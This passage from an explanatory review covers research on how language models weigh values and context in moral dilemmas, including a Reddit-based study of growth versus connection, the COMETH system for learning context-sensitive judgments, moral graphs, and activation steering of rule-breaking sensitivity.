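*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares real dilemmas from different parts of life. The dilemmas come from 5,728 posts on four Reddit forums: 3,095 from a forum for advice from women, 1,760 from one about careers, 484 from one about friendship and 389 from one for advice from men. Each post describes a choice between two options. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the resulting 2,288 values under growth, security, achievement and connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose between the options.

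For each pair of values, the researchers calculated how often a model chose the option supporting one value over the option supporting the other, then averaged these winning rates for each value. All three models had a higher winning rate for growth than for connection in all four forums, although DeepSeek's difference wasn't significant in the men's forum. Even in the friendship forum, the models tended to choose personal development over preserving a bond.

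The models' priorities changed somewhat between forums. All three models favoured security more, and growth less, on the women's forum than on the careers forum. The paper reports no such shared shift between the careers and friendship forums.

These differences are hard to explain because each forum has its own dilemmas. Career posts often set stability against growth, while friendship posts more often set security against connection. If people on the women's forum describe more dangerous situations, a sensible adviser would choose security more often there. People may also ask for help mostly when a friendship is already going badly. The study doesn't compare the models' choices with those of human advisers, so the preference for growth might be a bias or good advice. It also assigns each option only one value, although leaving a job can be about both security and growth.

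Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released successors to all of their models named here, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the reporting study's Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini. Alibaba has also released a successor to Qwen3. If the trend that Sauter and Schirmer saw in commercial models has continued, the newest models' verdicts may change even less with context, but that is a guess.

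### Teaching a model which differences matter

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, built COMETH, a system that learns from human judgments which features of a situation change the verdict. They wrote 300 scenarios about six kinds of act, including euthanasia, stealing and lying for one's own benefit. They then asked 101 people to judge 50 scenarios each, saying whether they blamed the act, supported it or were neutral.

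1. A language model identifies the main act in each scenario, so that all the cases of stealing end up together.
2. The system groups scenarios about the same act by how people judged them, whatever the wording.
3. A language model lists yes-or-no features that set the groups apart, such as whether the patient consented, and the system learns how strongly each feature points to each group.

The second step needs a measure of how different two sets of judgments are. If $P(r)$ is the share of people who gave response $r$ to a new scenario, and $Q(r)$ is the share in an existing group, the measure is

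$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_r P(r) \ln \frac{P(r)}{Q(r)}$$

A scenario joins the closest group if $D$ is below 0.12 and otherwise starts a new one. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. Of the people who judged it, 17.6% blamed him, 23.5% were neutral and 58.8% supported him. The group it joined averages 8.1%, 33.2% and 58.7%, so $D$ is about 0.06.

COMETH predicted the majority judgment in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% for the same language models when asked directly. That baseline is weak, since random guessing among three answers would score 33%. The models were small or medium-sized, and their scores depended heavily on the prompt. Llama's ranged from 41% to 64%, so a better prompt might remove much of COMETH's advantage. The groups are also noisy because only about 17 people judged each scenario.

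COMETH's main attraction is that a person can inspect the weights it has learned. For euthanasia, explicit consent makes the system more likely to place a case in the group that people support. A developer could use these weights to decide which details every value example should mention. But Morlat and colleagues fit the weights separately for each act, as a particularist might recommend, so what the system learns about consent in euthanasia doesn't help it judge a theft.

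Another option is to record people's values together with the contexts in which they apply. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues proposed the *moral graph*, which does this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention it as a step towards aligning models with principles instead of bare preferences. In the theft example, the graph could attach "give him a chance to put it right" to discovering a relative's first theft, and "protect the people who rely on you" to auditing a company's accounts. A preference pair that only marks one answer as better would leave the model to infer which value applies in which context.

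Developers can also adjust a model after training. Sauter and Schirmer steered Llama 3.1 8B with a direction calculated from the difference between its activations on the variations and on the base cases. They gave more weight to dilemmas where the variation had made the model more willing to break the rule. On 32 new dilemmas, adding the direction made the model respond more strongly to all three kinds of variation, and subtracting it made the model respond less. Steering also lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability by one to three percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity to context and a personal assistant more.

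However, the direction may not be specific to context. Strong subtraction pushed the shifts below zero, so the model became less willing to break the rule than in the base case. We would expect this if the direction partly encodes a general willingness to break rules. Steering also raises or lowers sensitivity for every case at once. It could make a model more lenient towards relatives in general, but it can't teach the model that a brother's first theft deserves a private talk while a brother's assault should go to the police.
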